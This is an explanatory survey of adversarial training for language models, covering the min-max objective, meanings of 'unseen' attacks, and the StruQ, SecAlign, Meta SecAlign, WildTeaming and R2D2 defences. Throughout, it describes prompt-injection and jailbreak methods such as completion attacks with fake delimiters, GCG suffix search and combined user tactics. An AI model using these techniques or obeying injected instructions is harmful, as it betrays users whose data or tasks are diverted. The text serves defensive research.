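# Training language models on rule-written and optimised attacks, and whether the robustness extends to unseen attacks

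## What the premise claims and what counts as an unseen attack

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with making a weapon, and to follow their user's instructions. Attackers can undo either behaviour with text alone. A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as an email, and those instructions divert the model from the user's task. For example, a model summarising an inbox might read a planted message and forward private mail to a stranger. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks mostly extract content that is dangerous to the public, while injections harm a particular user, whose files or messages the attacker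 wants to steal or alter.

Adversarial training is one of the main defences against both. The developer gathers attacks, pairs each with the behaviour the model should have shown (a refusal, or the answer to the user's real question), and trains the model on the pairs. Some of the attacks are rule-written (papers usually call these heuristic), so a template, a fixed strategy or a program produces them without feedback from the target model. Others are optimised by a search that uses the target model's responses or gradients to improve each attempt.

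The training set contains only attacks that someone has already written or generated. The case for the method therefore depends on the premise that, in Nasr and colleagues' words, "training on a diverse set of attacks will generalize to unseen ones" and so protect broadly. They say this premise underlies defences including StruQ and Meta SecAlign, which target prompt injections, and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues are critics whose attacks broke all three defences, so their wording may not match what the designers claimed.

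The premise combines two claims. The first is that a model gets better at resisting the attacks it trains on, which is ordinary supervised learning. The second, that training on varied attacks also helps the model resist other attacks, is much less obvious. A classifier trained on many photographs of dogs recognises new dogs because the new photographs come from roughly the same source as the old ones, whereas an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and has every reason to take them from a different source.

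### The average and the worst case

Research on image classifiers supplied the standard statement of what adversarial training should achieve. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $L$ the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change $\delta$ that the attacker may make to the input. The formula reads from the inside out. For each input, the attacker finds the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the developer then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on those worst cases. The worst change depends on $\theta$,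 so the search has to run again after each adjustment. Training that regenerates its attacks against the current model as it learns is called in-loop training. For a language model, one can replace $x+\delta$ with $a(x)$, the request $x$ after an attack $a$ has rewritten it, and let $y$ be the response the developer wants.

Training on a fixed collection of attacks $a_1,\dots,a_k$, in proportions $w_1,\dots,w_k$, solves a different problem:

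$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,L(\theta,\,a_i(x),\,y)\Big]$$

The maximum has become a weighted average, and the attacks no longer depend on $\theta$. If the min-max loss is close to zero, no attack in $\mathcal{S}$ works, but the average can be low even when some attacks still work.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden content. Suppose a model trained on three families of jailbreak has an ASR of 2% on each of them, but 90% on a fourth family that was absent from training. A test set with 97 prompts from the trained families and three from the fourth has an expected ASR of about 4.6%, which looks like a strong defence. But an attacker who has noticed the fourth family can use only that family and succeed 90% of the time. Adding more test prompts from the trained families would lower the reported average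 further without lowering the attacker's success rate.

The average does carry some information about attacks on the list. If each family gets one attempt per request, the at-least-one ASR (the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack from a set succeeds) is at least the highest of the separate rates and at most their sum. For the three trained families, it therefore lies between 2% and 6%. Adding the fourth family raises it to at least 90%. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, formally define both quantities, as the average error rate over several types of attack and as the error rate against an adversary who picks the worst type for each input. The worst-case rate is never lower than the average, and they consider it the more natural measure for security.

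In a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference, some entrants submitted image classifiers and others submitted attacks. The organisers scored each classifier by its average accuracy over all the attacks. The winner scored 95.3%, but *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that the winner's accuracy fell as low as 11.8% on some of the attacks. A different entry had the highest worst-case accuracy, at 53.6%.

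### Four meanings of "unseen"

Whether a model resists "unseen" attacks depends heavily on what the experimenter held back. Four different things go by the name.

The mildest kind of unseen attack is a new prompt produced by a known method. The developer uses the same template or search procedure with different harmful requests, or reruns the search from another starting point. This is the usual split between training and test data, and success on it mainly shows that the model has not just memorised particular strings.

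When the task or tool is new, the attack strategy stays the same but the setting changes. A model might train on injections hidden in documents while it answers questions, then face a similar injection in a calendar entry while it books a meeting. The distinction matters most for agents, which are models that act through software tools, because no training set covers every tool they will use.

An attack from a new family works by a different mechanism from the attacks used in training. For example, a model might be trained on role-play jailbreaks and tested on requests in cipher or near-gibberish strings found by an optimiser. But the boundaries between families are unclear. Two templates that both impersonate an authority could count as one family or two, and a developer who counts them as two can easily report generalisation to a new family. That claim means little unless the developer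 also says how much the held-out family differs from the trained ones.

An adaptive attack is one designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. It is unseen in the sense that the attacker chose it after the defender had finished. This meaning can overlap with the others, since the attack may come from an old family or a new one. A model can resist crude attacks from a new family and still fall to an attack from a familiar family that has been tuned to that model.

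A static test, unlike an adaptive one, uses attacks fixed before the defence existed or without regard to it. Nasr and colleagues complain that most evaluations of language-model defences reuse old datasets of prompts that worked against an earlier model when they were published. Other evaluations run an off-the-shelf optimiser on the defended model with a small computing budget. These are borderline cases because the optimiser responds to the model but hasn't been adapted to the defence, and Nasr and colleagues don't call them adaptive. They follow older practice in computer security and assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power. One successful attack is enough to prove a weakness, but even if every attack in such a test fails, the defence may still have a weakness that these attackers did not find.

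For a limited version of the premise there is a theorem. Tramèr and colleagues adapted a result about models that train on data from several sources and then meet data from another. Let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ be the attacks used in training, $\mathcal{A}^*$ a future attack, $\hat{R}$ the model's average loss on its $N$ training examples and $R$ its expected loss on the future attack. Then for every model $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ from which training selects, with probability at least $1-p$,

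$$R(h,\mathcal{A}^*)\ \le\ \hat{R}(h,\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}})+\text{disc}_{\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}},\mathcal{A}^*)+2R_N(\mathcal{H})+O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\right)$$

The last two terms shrink as the training set grows, which leaves mainly the discrepancy, $\text{disc}_{\mathcal{H}}$. For each training attack, any two models in the class agree with each other at some rate on that attack and at some rate on the future attack. The discrepancy is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of models, averaged over the training attacks. It is small when the training attacks and the future attack sort models into strong and weak in much the same way.

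Because the discrepancy in this inequality is an average, adding another attack family to the training set lowers it only if that family is closer to the future attack than the existing families are on average, so diversity alone does not tighten the bound. The inequality is an upper limit, so a model may do better than the bound. The inequality also applies to an adaptive attacker, who chooses $\mathcal{A}^*$ after seeing $h$, but it gives the defender little protection. If the chosen attack succeeds often against a model with low training loss, the inequality implies that its discrepancy from the training attacks is large. The theorem therefore protects against future attacks that resemble the training attacks. Whether real attacks will resemble them is an empirical question, and Nasr and colleagues expect that they will not, since attackers are free to try anything.

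### What image classification taught

Researchers had tried versions of the premise on image classifiers years before they tried it on chatbots. An attack on a classifier is usually a change to the pixel values, too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give the wrong label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a very cheap one, the fast gradient sign method:

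$$\eta=\varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The attacker computes, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images, and recomputed the attacks against the current model throughout training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Although random noise is about as varied as training data can be, training on noise of the same maximum size left the error rate on attacked images at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

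The 17.9% measures resistance to the one-step attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained networks the same way and then attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and pulls the image back into the allowed set after each one. For large $\varepsilon$, the training gave no robustness against PGD, because the network had overfitted to the narrow range of images that a single step produces.

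Tramèr and colleagues found an explanation for this failure. A model can lower its loss on one-step attacks by resisting them, or by curving its loss surface near each image so that a single gradient points the wrong way and the attack becomes ineffective. They tested a classifier for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, after one-step adversarial training. Its error rate under the one-step attack was 26.6%, compared with 69.6% for the undefended version. Adding a small random step before the gradient step, to escape the curved region, raised the error rate to 64.8%. Attacks computed on the defended model were also weaker against undefended models, which fits this explanation.

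Their remedy was to take some of the training attacks from other, already trained models, computed in advance so that the model in training could not distort the gradients. For one network, this reduced the worst error rate over a set of attacks borrowed from models held out of training to 27.0%, compared with 34.5% under ordinary one-step training. The gain did not extend to stronger attacks computed on the defended model itself. Variety among the source models also added little. For a second network, using three source models instead of two lowered the worst error on borrowed attacks from 34.0% to 33.4%, but raised the error under the direct one-step attack from 30.0% to 43.3%.

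Nasr and colleagues sum up this history by saying that training on fixed or weak perturbations "does not generalize and quickly fails under adaptive attacks". The claim about adaptive attacks holds up well, but "does not generalize" is too sweeping for the borrowed attacks just described, and it is hard to reconcile with another paper they cite for it. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that training on the weak one-step attack can be enough. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, one-step training from the unaltered image gave 0.00% accuracy under a strong PGD attack. Starting each one-step attack from a random point inside the allowed set raised accuracy to 44.01%, not far below the 50.69% they got from full PGD training. However, a step twice the size of the allowed perturbation brought accuracy back to 0.00%, a collapse they named catastrophic overfitting.

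*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter on average, since the single gradient is a better guide to the true loss over a shorter distance. It rejects the explanation, similar to one Wong and colleagues suggested, that the random start makes the training attacks more diverse. At larger perturbation sizes, even the random start does not prevent the collapse. On this account, the success of training depends on how closely the attack approximates the inner maximum, so a weak attack is enough wherever it does this well.

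In-loop training against PGD was the approach that lasted. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they ran with full access to its parameters, and their CIFAR10 network kept 45.8%, down from 87.3% on clean images. Both networks did about as well or better against an attack that maximises a different loss function and was not used in training. Their robustness therefore generalised to new search procedures within the same set $\mathcal{S}$.

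The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply outside that set, even when perturbations were only slightly larger than those used in training. Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees before applying a standard iterative attack, and accuracy fell to 65%, although rotation alone caused errors on fewer than 5% of images. When they also flipped five random pixels per image, accuracy fell below 50%.

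### Several kinds of perturbation at once

The obvious response is to train on a larger set of perturbations. Image researchers measure the size of a perturbation in several ways: $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel, $\ell_1$ is the sum of all the changes, and $\ell_2$ is the Euclidean length. Training can cover all of these, as well as rotations and shifts, which comes closer to the "diverse set" of the premise.

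Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some problems no model can be robust to two types of attack at once. Their example has one strong feature that usually matches the label and many weak features that are each weakly correlated with it. A tiny $\ell_\infty$ change cannot flip the strong feature, but it can shift all the weak ones together. An $\ell_1$ change can flip the strong feature, but this uses its whole budget and leaves nothing for the weak ones. A classifier has to rely on either the strong feature or the weak ones, and for suitable budgets its average error over the two attacks is at least one half, no better than guessing. The example is deliberately simple, and they do not offer it as proof that real data behave this way.

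Their experiments showed a milder form of the conflict. Training on several types together usually raised error by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training for each type alone. On MNIST with all three norms, the outcome was much worse. The model seemed to resist $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks because its gradients had become useless to the attacker, and attacks that need no gradients cut its accuracy to 52%. They also built attacks that blend two types, such as a small rotation with a little pixel noise. These can beat a model that withstands the strongest attack of either type, and nothing obvious prevents jailbreaks that combine two known tricks from doing the same.

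How training combines the attack types also matters. It can use attacks of every type, which minimises the average loss, or only the worst attack for each input. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) reports a slight advantage for the worst-case version, though not in every setting, and least of all when one attack is far stronger than the other. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) improved the worst-case approach by merging the searches for each type. At each step, their attack tries one move of each type, keeps whichever raises the loss most, and continues from there. Accuracy against the worst of the three norms reached 58.4% on MNIST and 47.0% on CIFAR10, compared with at most 42.1% and 40.6% for simpler combinations. These gains are substantial, but they were measured on the same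 three norms used in training.

Both halves of the min-max problem are harder for language. A bound on pixel changes at least defines $\mathcal{S}$ for images, but nobody has a comparable definition of the texts an attacker might write. The inner search also takes far more computation. Mądry and colleagues needed seven gradient steps per image to train on CIFAR10. By the count of Nasr and colleagues, GCG, a widely used gradient-guided search for jailbreaks, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a single 20-token suffix. This gives developers a good reason to prepare their attacks in advance.

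## Attack examples written by rule

The simplest way to prepare attacks in advance is to write a program that inserts them into ordinary training examples. Each attack takes almost no work to produce, and a public dataset of instructions can yield tens of thousands. The program adds the false instruction, so the developer already knows which instruction is genuine and what the right answer is, and nobody has to label the examples or grade responses.

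Three related defences against prompt injection, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, use data of this kind. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner of UC Berkeley worked on all three, the later two with colleagues at Meta. The defences use nearly the same training attacks but quite different training objectives and tests, so comparing them helps show where the robustness comes from.

### StruQ: separating instructions from data

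A language model receives its instruction and its data as one stream of text, and often follows instructions wherever they appear in it. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data and the database runs them. Programmers solved that problem by passing commands and data to the database separately. StruQ, short for structured queries, tries to do the same for language models. It consists of a front end, a conventional program that formats each query, and a model trained on that format.

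The front end places delimiters before the instruction, the data and the response. In the standard format that StruQ adapts, these delimiters are plain text, so an attacker can copy them exactly. StruQ instead uses reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries that serve only as delimiters. The front end deletes any string in the data that would become a reserved token, and repeats this until none remain, because deleting one can create another.

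The model still has to learn what the delimiters mean. Chen and colleagues started with two base models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and with Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers. They left half the examples unchanged to preserve usefulness. They gave a quarter a plain injection, which appends the instruction and data of another random example to the end of the data. The remaining quarter received a completion attack, in which the data also contain a fake answer to the genuine instruction, set off by fake delimiters, so that the task looks finished and the injected instruction looks like the next one. Examples without a data part stayed clean because they have no place for an injection.

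Suppose example $j$ consists of an instruction $p_j$, data $d_j$ and answer $r_j$, and example $i$ is the random one. With $\|$ for joining strings, a plain injection gives the training pair

$$x=(p_j,\; d_j\,\|\,p_i\,\|\,d_i),\qquad y_w=r_j$$

The desired answer $y_w$ is the original answer, as if the injection were absent. Training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of that answer:

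$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}}=-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Because the injected instructions come from the same dataset as the genuine ones, the model cannot separate them by style or content and has to rely on position. The shared source may matter a great deal. BIPIA, a similar defence by another group, was trained on injections whose instructions came from a different source. When Chen and colleagues reproduced it, an attack telling the model to ignore its previous instructions succeeded 5% of the time on BIPIA's own test set and 54% of the time on Chen and colleagues' test set. The same attack never succeeded against StruQ on either set. Chen and colleagues suspect that the BIPIA model had partly learned to reject one kind of instruction wherever it appeared. However, BIPIA also lacked clean training examples and a filtering front end, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

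The main tests used 208 examples from a separate dataset, AlpacaFarm, each with a command added at the end of the data to print a fixed word. Several rule-written attacks were absent from training: "ignore" attacks like the one just described, control characters that imitate deleting text, translations into Chinese and Spanish, and 20 prompts from entrants in a prompt-hacking competition. No rule-written attack succeeded more than 2% of the time on either model. The competition prompts had worked 52% of the time on the undefended Llama model and 38% on the undefended Mistral model.

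Some of these low figures are weaker evidence than others that the training works. Plain injection worked only 6% of the time on the undefended Llama model, so there was little to defend against. A completion attack with the real delimiters had worked 96% of the time, but the filter removes those delimiters before the model reads them. Near-miss delimiters, with altered capitals or a spelling mistake, test the training better because Chen and colleagues designed them to get past the filter. These succeeded up to 93% of the time on undefended models and at most 1% of the time on StruQ models.

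Optimised attacks succeeded much more often against StruQ. In TAP, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the injection based on the target's responses. StruQ reduced TAP's ASR from 97% to 9% on Llama, and from 100% to 36% on Mistral. Against GCG, the gradient-guided search, the ASR fell from 97% to 58% on Llama and from 99% to 56% on Mistral. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to tailoring. Of the TAP injections they generated against StruQ models, 68% were closely related in meaning to the genuine instruction, whereas the training program appends a randomly chosen instruction. Nasr and colleagues later broke StruQ in every case they tried, using an attack tuned by reinforcement learning.

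The reported loss of usefulness was small. GPT-4 judged whether each model's answers were better than those of an older reference model. The win rate went from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral, with a standard error of 0.7 points.

### SecAlign: preference optimisation

In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) kept StruQ's two kinds of training attack but changed the objective. They argue that supervised training does not reliably make the attacker's answer less likely. An image classifier has few labels, so raising the probability of the right one necessarily lowers the others. But a language model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has $V^L$ possible answers of length $L$, so training can raise the probability of the good answer and barely affect that of the answer the attacker wants.

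Each SecAlign example therefore includes an undesired answer $y_l$, the response to the injected instruction. In one example from the paper, the genuine instruction is to write a Python function, the data describe the function's task as checking whether a number is prime, and the injected instruction is a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The desired answer is the function, and the undesired answer is a reply about dinosaurs already in the original dataset. About 90% of the attacks are plain injections and about 10% are completion attacks, all placed at the end of the data.

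Preference optimisation is a family of methods that train a model to favour one answer over another, usually to match human judgements. SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tracks how far training has moved the log-probability of each answer $y$:

$$\Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those under a frozen copy from before training. The loss compares this change for the desired answer with the change for the undesired one:

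$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecAlign}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly a change in probability affects the loss. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then lowers the log-probability of the undesired answer by 20 and leaves the desired answer alone, the loss falls to about 0.13. The model can therefore reduce the loss just by making the undesired answer less likely, which the StruQ loss does not reward directly. On Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the undesired answers was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign.

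Chen and colleagues decided against training on optimised attacks because generating them needed too much compute. GCG took over 30 minutes per example, and they estimated that using it during training would take thousands of GPU hours even for Alpaca. SecAlign training on Llama-7B took two hours on four GPUs. They accept that their fixed attacks only loosely represent the inner maximum in Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem.

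The tests used rule-written ignore attacks, completion attacks with new delimiters, and combinations of the two. SecAlign reduced the ASR of all of these to 0% on five models, but StruQ had already reduced it to 4% or less. The two defences differed more on three optimised attacks, all absent from training: GCG; AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write attack suffixes; and NeuralExec, which optimises one wrapper to put around many different injections. The table gives the highest ASR among the three.

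| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |
| Llama-7B | 97% | 60% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 41% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B | 98% | 43% | 9% |

This is a large improvement against attacks from new families, and more diverse training attacks cannot explain it, because both defences trained on the same two kinds of attack. The training algorithm also strongly affected robustness to GCG, an unseen attack, when Chen and colleagues trained Llama-7B on the same preference data with three different algorithms. The GCG success rate was 15% with DPO, 34% with ORPO and 9% with KTO.

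The claim in the SecAlign abstract that the method "generalizes well against unknown and yet-to-come attacks" is too strong. The abstract also puts the attack success rates below 10%, although the rate on Llama-7B reached 14%. GCG runs stalled at a high loss on the SecAlign model, which the paper interprets as a sign of robustness. It may be, but a search can also stall because the gradients no longer guide it well, as happened with image classifiers after one-step training. A different search might still succeed.

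Results on other benchmarks were encouraging but more mixed. SEP contains about 9,100 examples, each with its own injected instruction. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, SecAlign cut the ASR of ignore attacks from 64.0% to 6.5% when the injection came at the end of the data, as in training, and from 54.7% to 11.0% when it came at the start. StruQ had lower ASRs, 0.1% and 2.1%, but its answers to the genuine instructions were much worse. In a comparison where 50% means parity with the undefended model, StruQ scored 18.9% and SecAlign 46.6%. SecAlign also kept its win rate on general instructions, but lost two to three points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

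### Meta SecAlign and the cost to agents

These usefulness tests mostly involved a single instruction and a single answer. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and tested it as an agent. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks that require software tools, the undefended model completed 59.8% of the tasks and the SecAlign version completed 6.2%. No injections succeeded against the SecAlign version, but this is weak evidence of robustness because an agent that does so little is also unlikely to carry out injected instructions.

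In AgentDojo, the model often returned an empty answer, partly because SecAlign always put the training injections at the end of the data. The model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, an example of shortcut learning. AgentDojo puts the user's request after a system message full of legitimate instructions, so the model ignored the request.

Meta SecAlign changes the training data in two ways. First, it places plain injections at the end of the data in 45% of examples and at the beginning in another 45%. The remaining 10% are completion attacks. Second, it replaces the old answers in the Alpaca data with answers the model itself generates before defensive training. The model's answer to the clean input becomes $y_w$, and its answer to the injected instruction alone becomes $y_l$. Meta SecAlign also adds a separate role for untrusted data to chat formats. The loss is still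 DPO.

Both changes were necessary. The model completed 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks when trained on its own answers with injections only at the end, or on the old answers with varied injection positions, and 84.5% when trained with both changes. Training on the same attacks with answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, gave 57.7%. It also weakened security, with an ASR on SEP of 36.2%, compared with 4.0% for the model's own answers. Chen and colleagues argue that training on another model's answers teaches that model's style as well as the defence.

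On the static AgentDojo test, Meta SecAlign reduced the ASR from 14.7% to 1.9%, or about 18 of 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's. The test used a single fixed attack template, the strongest built into the benchmark. Both models received a reminder of the user's request after the untrusted data. Without the reminder, Meta SecAlign reduced the ASR from 23.0% to 2.3%. The ASR with Meta SecAlign was therefore about 2% with or without the reminder, but this result covers only one template, which was written without regard to this defence.

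The result still shows modest generalisation. Training used only general instructions from Alpaca, with no tool calls or web pages, yet the robustness carried over to agents. ASR stayed below 5% on all six static benchmarks. In another test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 insert two to ten injections into the middle of news articles, worded to fit the surrounding text. All were instructions to output the same fixed word. The undefended model followed them in 52.9% of cases and Meta SecAlign in none, although Meta SecAlign's training had put injections only at the beginning or end.

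Against GCG, the ASR fell from 98.1% to 47.1% on the 70B model, slightly better than the 53.8% for SecAlign. On an 8B model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell to 20.7%, compared with 28.8% for SecAlign. The earlier SecAlign paper reported 0% for GCG on a similar model, Llama3-8B-Instruct. This discrepancy is a reason not to treat any of the low GCG figures as a general property of the method, though it isn't a failed replication, because the models and prompt formats differ. Chen and colleagues state that Meta SecAlign remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

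The 70B model now lost little usefulness. Its largest drop across eight benchmarks was 2.7 points on web navigation, which is one of that benchmark's 37 test tasks. Its AgentDojo performance rose from 59.8% to 84.5%, but this gain was specific to this Llama model, which before training often failed to issue a usable tool call or kept repeating one. On three other models in the paper's 2026 revision, AgentDojo performance fell by one or two points. After training to ignore instructions in data, the 70B model could still work with them as text. When asked to rewrite a sentence that was a command, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% before training.

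### No optimised attacks in the training data

StruQ and Meta SecAlign did not train on optimised attacks, although Nasr and colleagues describe both, along with Circuit Breakers, as generating their training attacks with "a mixture of programmatic heuristics and optimization procedures". StruQ's algorithm joins strings from existing datasets, and Chen and colleagues state that the model was never trained on an optimised attack. Meta SecAlign trained only on what its designers call "simple static" injections. The description would not fit the original SecAlign either, since its designers used optimised attacks only for testing. The preference optimisation in both SecAlign models changes the model's parameters and does not search for attacks.

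The successful attacks on StruQ and Meta SecAlign are evidence about models trained on rule-written attacks alone. They cannot show that training on a mixture of rule-written and optimised attacks fails, because neither defence used such a mixture.

### Variety and volume

An experiment in the StruQ paper gives the most direct evidence on whether more varied rules help. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-7B on different kinds of altered example, without the special front end. Each time, they left half the training set unmodified and filled the other half with one kind of altered example or equal shares of two. The training set stayed the same size, so any difference comes from the kinds of example. The "combined" attack in the table joins an ignore attack and a completion attack with extra blank space.

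| Altered examples in training | Plain ASR | Ignore ASR | Completion ASR | Combined ASR | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6% | 12% | 29% | 41% | 67.2% |
| Plain | 0% | 0% | 5% | 16% | 66.0% |
| Completion | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 66.1% |
| Plain and completion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.0% |
| Wrong delimiters | 4% | 14% | 43% | 70% | 60.3% |
| Plain and wrong delimiters | 0% | 0.5% | 9% | 25% | 63.3% |

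Training on plain injections was enough to stop ignore attacks, which the model had not seen. This is unsurprising, because an ignore attack is a plain injection with a sentence in front. The combined attack still worked 16% of the time. Adding completion attacks to the training data brought every attack's success rate to zero, which is the best evidence in these papers that training on varied attacks helps. But training on completion attacks alone did almost as well, with a highest attack success rate of 3%, or only about six of the 208 test cases.

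More variety also made results worse in one case. The "wrong delimiters" examples replace the genuine delimiters with fake ones and teach the model to reject the query. When these examples replaced half the plain injections, the success rate of the combined attack rose from 16% to 25%, and the win rate fell by 2.7 points. Training on these examples alone left the model more vulnerable than no defence. Adding a new kind of example helped when it taught the behaviour that the test required. This fits the theorem from image classification, in which closeness to the future attack matters more than diversity.

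When Chen and colleagues trained SecAlign on different fractions of the data, keeping the same two kinds of attack, more examples also improved both security and usefulness. But with only 20% of the data, SecAlign had a lower ASR than StruQ had with all of it, so a fivefold increase in data made less difference than the change of objective.

### Jailbreak tactics mined from users

Borrowing another example's instruction does not work for jailbreaks. An injection is an instruction in the wrong place, so any harmless instruction can serve as one. In a jailbreak, the harmful request comes from the user, where genuine requests belong, and the attack lies in how the user presents it. To generate jailbreaks by rule, a developer first needs a list of such presentations.

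*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a method, WildTeaming, that collects jailbreak tactics from real users' conversations with chatbots, some by hand and others automatically with GPT-4. A tactic might be a fictional setting or a claim to special authority. The method then combines tactics at random and applies them to harmful requests. Random combination needs no feedback from the target model, so the prompts count as rule-written, even if users first found the tactics by trial and error on other chatbots. The accompanying dataset, WildJailbreak, has one part for safety training and another for evaluation.

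The labels need more care here than with injections. The developer knows that the model should refuse the underlying harmful request, but if every fictional setting in the training data ends in a refusal, the model can lower its loss by refusing fiction in general. To prevent this over-refusal, the training data must also include harmless requests that use the same tactics and receive ordinary answers.

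Randomly combining tactics quickly produces many examples, since a list of 100 tactics taken three at a time gives 161,700 combinations, and each can apply to many requests. Training on these combinations prepares a model for attackers who blend known tricks, as in the combined attack from the StruQ experiment. But every combination draws on the same 100 tactics, so recombining them is unlikely to produce a method that no user had tried when the conversations took place. This includes the near-gibberish suffixes that GCG finds, which people don't tend to type.

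## Attack examples found by optimisation

A search adapts each prompt to a particular model and exploits that model's weaknesses, including some that nobody has noticed. It can therefore find attacks that no list of human tactics contains, and it usually comes closer than a template to the inner maximum that in-loop training calls for.

Finding attacks by optimisation takes a lot of computation, which is a particular drawback when the next update to the model may make a newly found prompt useless. Much of the research on optimised training attacks is therefore about reducing that computation.

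### Token search and rewriting

GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, adds a string of tokens called a suffix to the end of a harmful request. The attacker chooses a target string $t$, typically an opening in which the model agrees to help, and looks for the prompt $x$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GCG}}=-\log p_\theta(t\mid x)$$

Here $p_\theta(t\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, begins its answer with $t$. GCG changes only the suffix, not the request. It uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for single tokens, keeps the best one it finds, and repeats. It cannot take small steps, as PGD does on pixel values, because tokens are discrete. The loss does not reward readable text, so the suffixes often look like gibberish.

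PAIR and TAP need no gradients. Both use a second language model, the attacker model, to revise the prompt after each response, and TAP explores several lines of revision as a tree. Their prompts are readable and look more like the jailbreaks people write. A developer can pair any successful prompt with a refusal and train on it, but the experiments below use PAIR and TAP only for testing.

### R2D2: a pool of attacks updated during training

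*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models, using a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours. It also introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), a training method that runs GCG inside the training loop. One GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on one A100 GPU. R2D2 updates the model 500 times and uses eight attacks per update, so running every attack from scratch would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours. The whole R2D2 run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

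R2D2 saves computation by keeping a pool of 180 attacks throughout training. Before each update, it draws eight at random and improves each with five GCG steps against the current model, starting from where the last search stopped. The model then trains on the improved attacks, which return to the pool. After every 50 updates, R2D2 resets a random 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

Two losses apply to each attack. One pushes the model away from the target string $t$, and the other pulls it towards a fixed refusal:

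$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log p_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)$$

The away loss is about 2.3 if the model gives the target string a probability of 0.9, but only 0.01 if the probability is 0.01. It serves a similar purpose to the undesired answer in SecAlign. A third loss, from ordinary supervised training on harmless conversations, is meant to preserve usefulness.

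The pool only roughly approximates the worst case. R2D2 runs 20,000 GCG steps in total, or about 111 for each of the 180 places in the pool, compared with 500 in a full GCG run. Resets also end many individual attacks early.

R2D2 was probably the first large test of training a language model on attacks optimised during the training itself. Mazeika and colleagues cite two similar efforts. An earlier experiment trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts and reported negative results, and a concurrent method generated new attacks four times during training.

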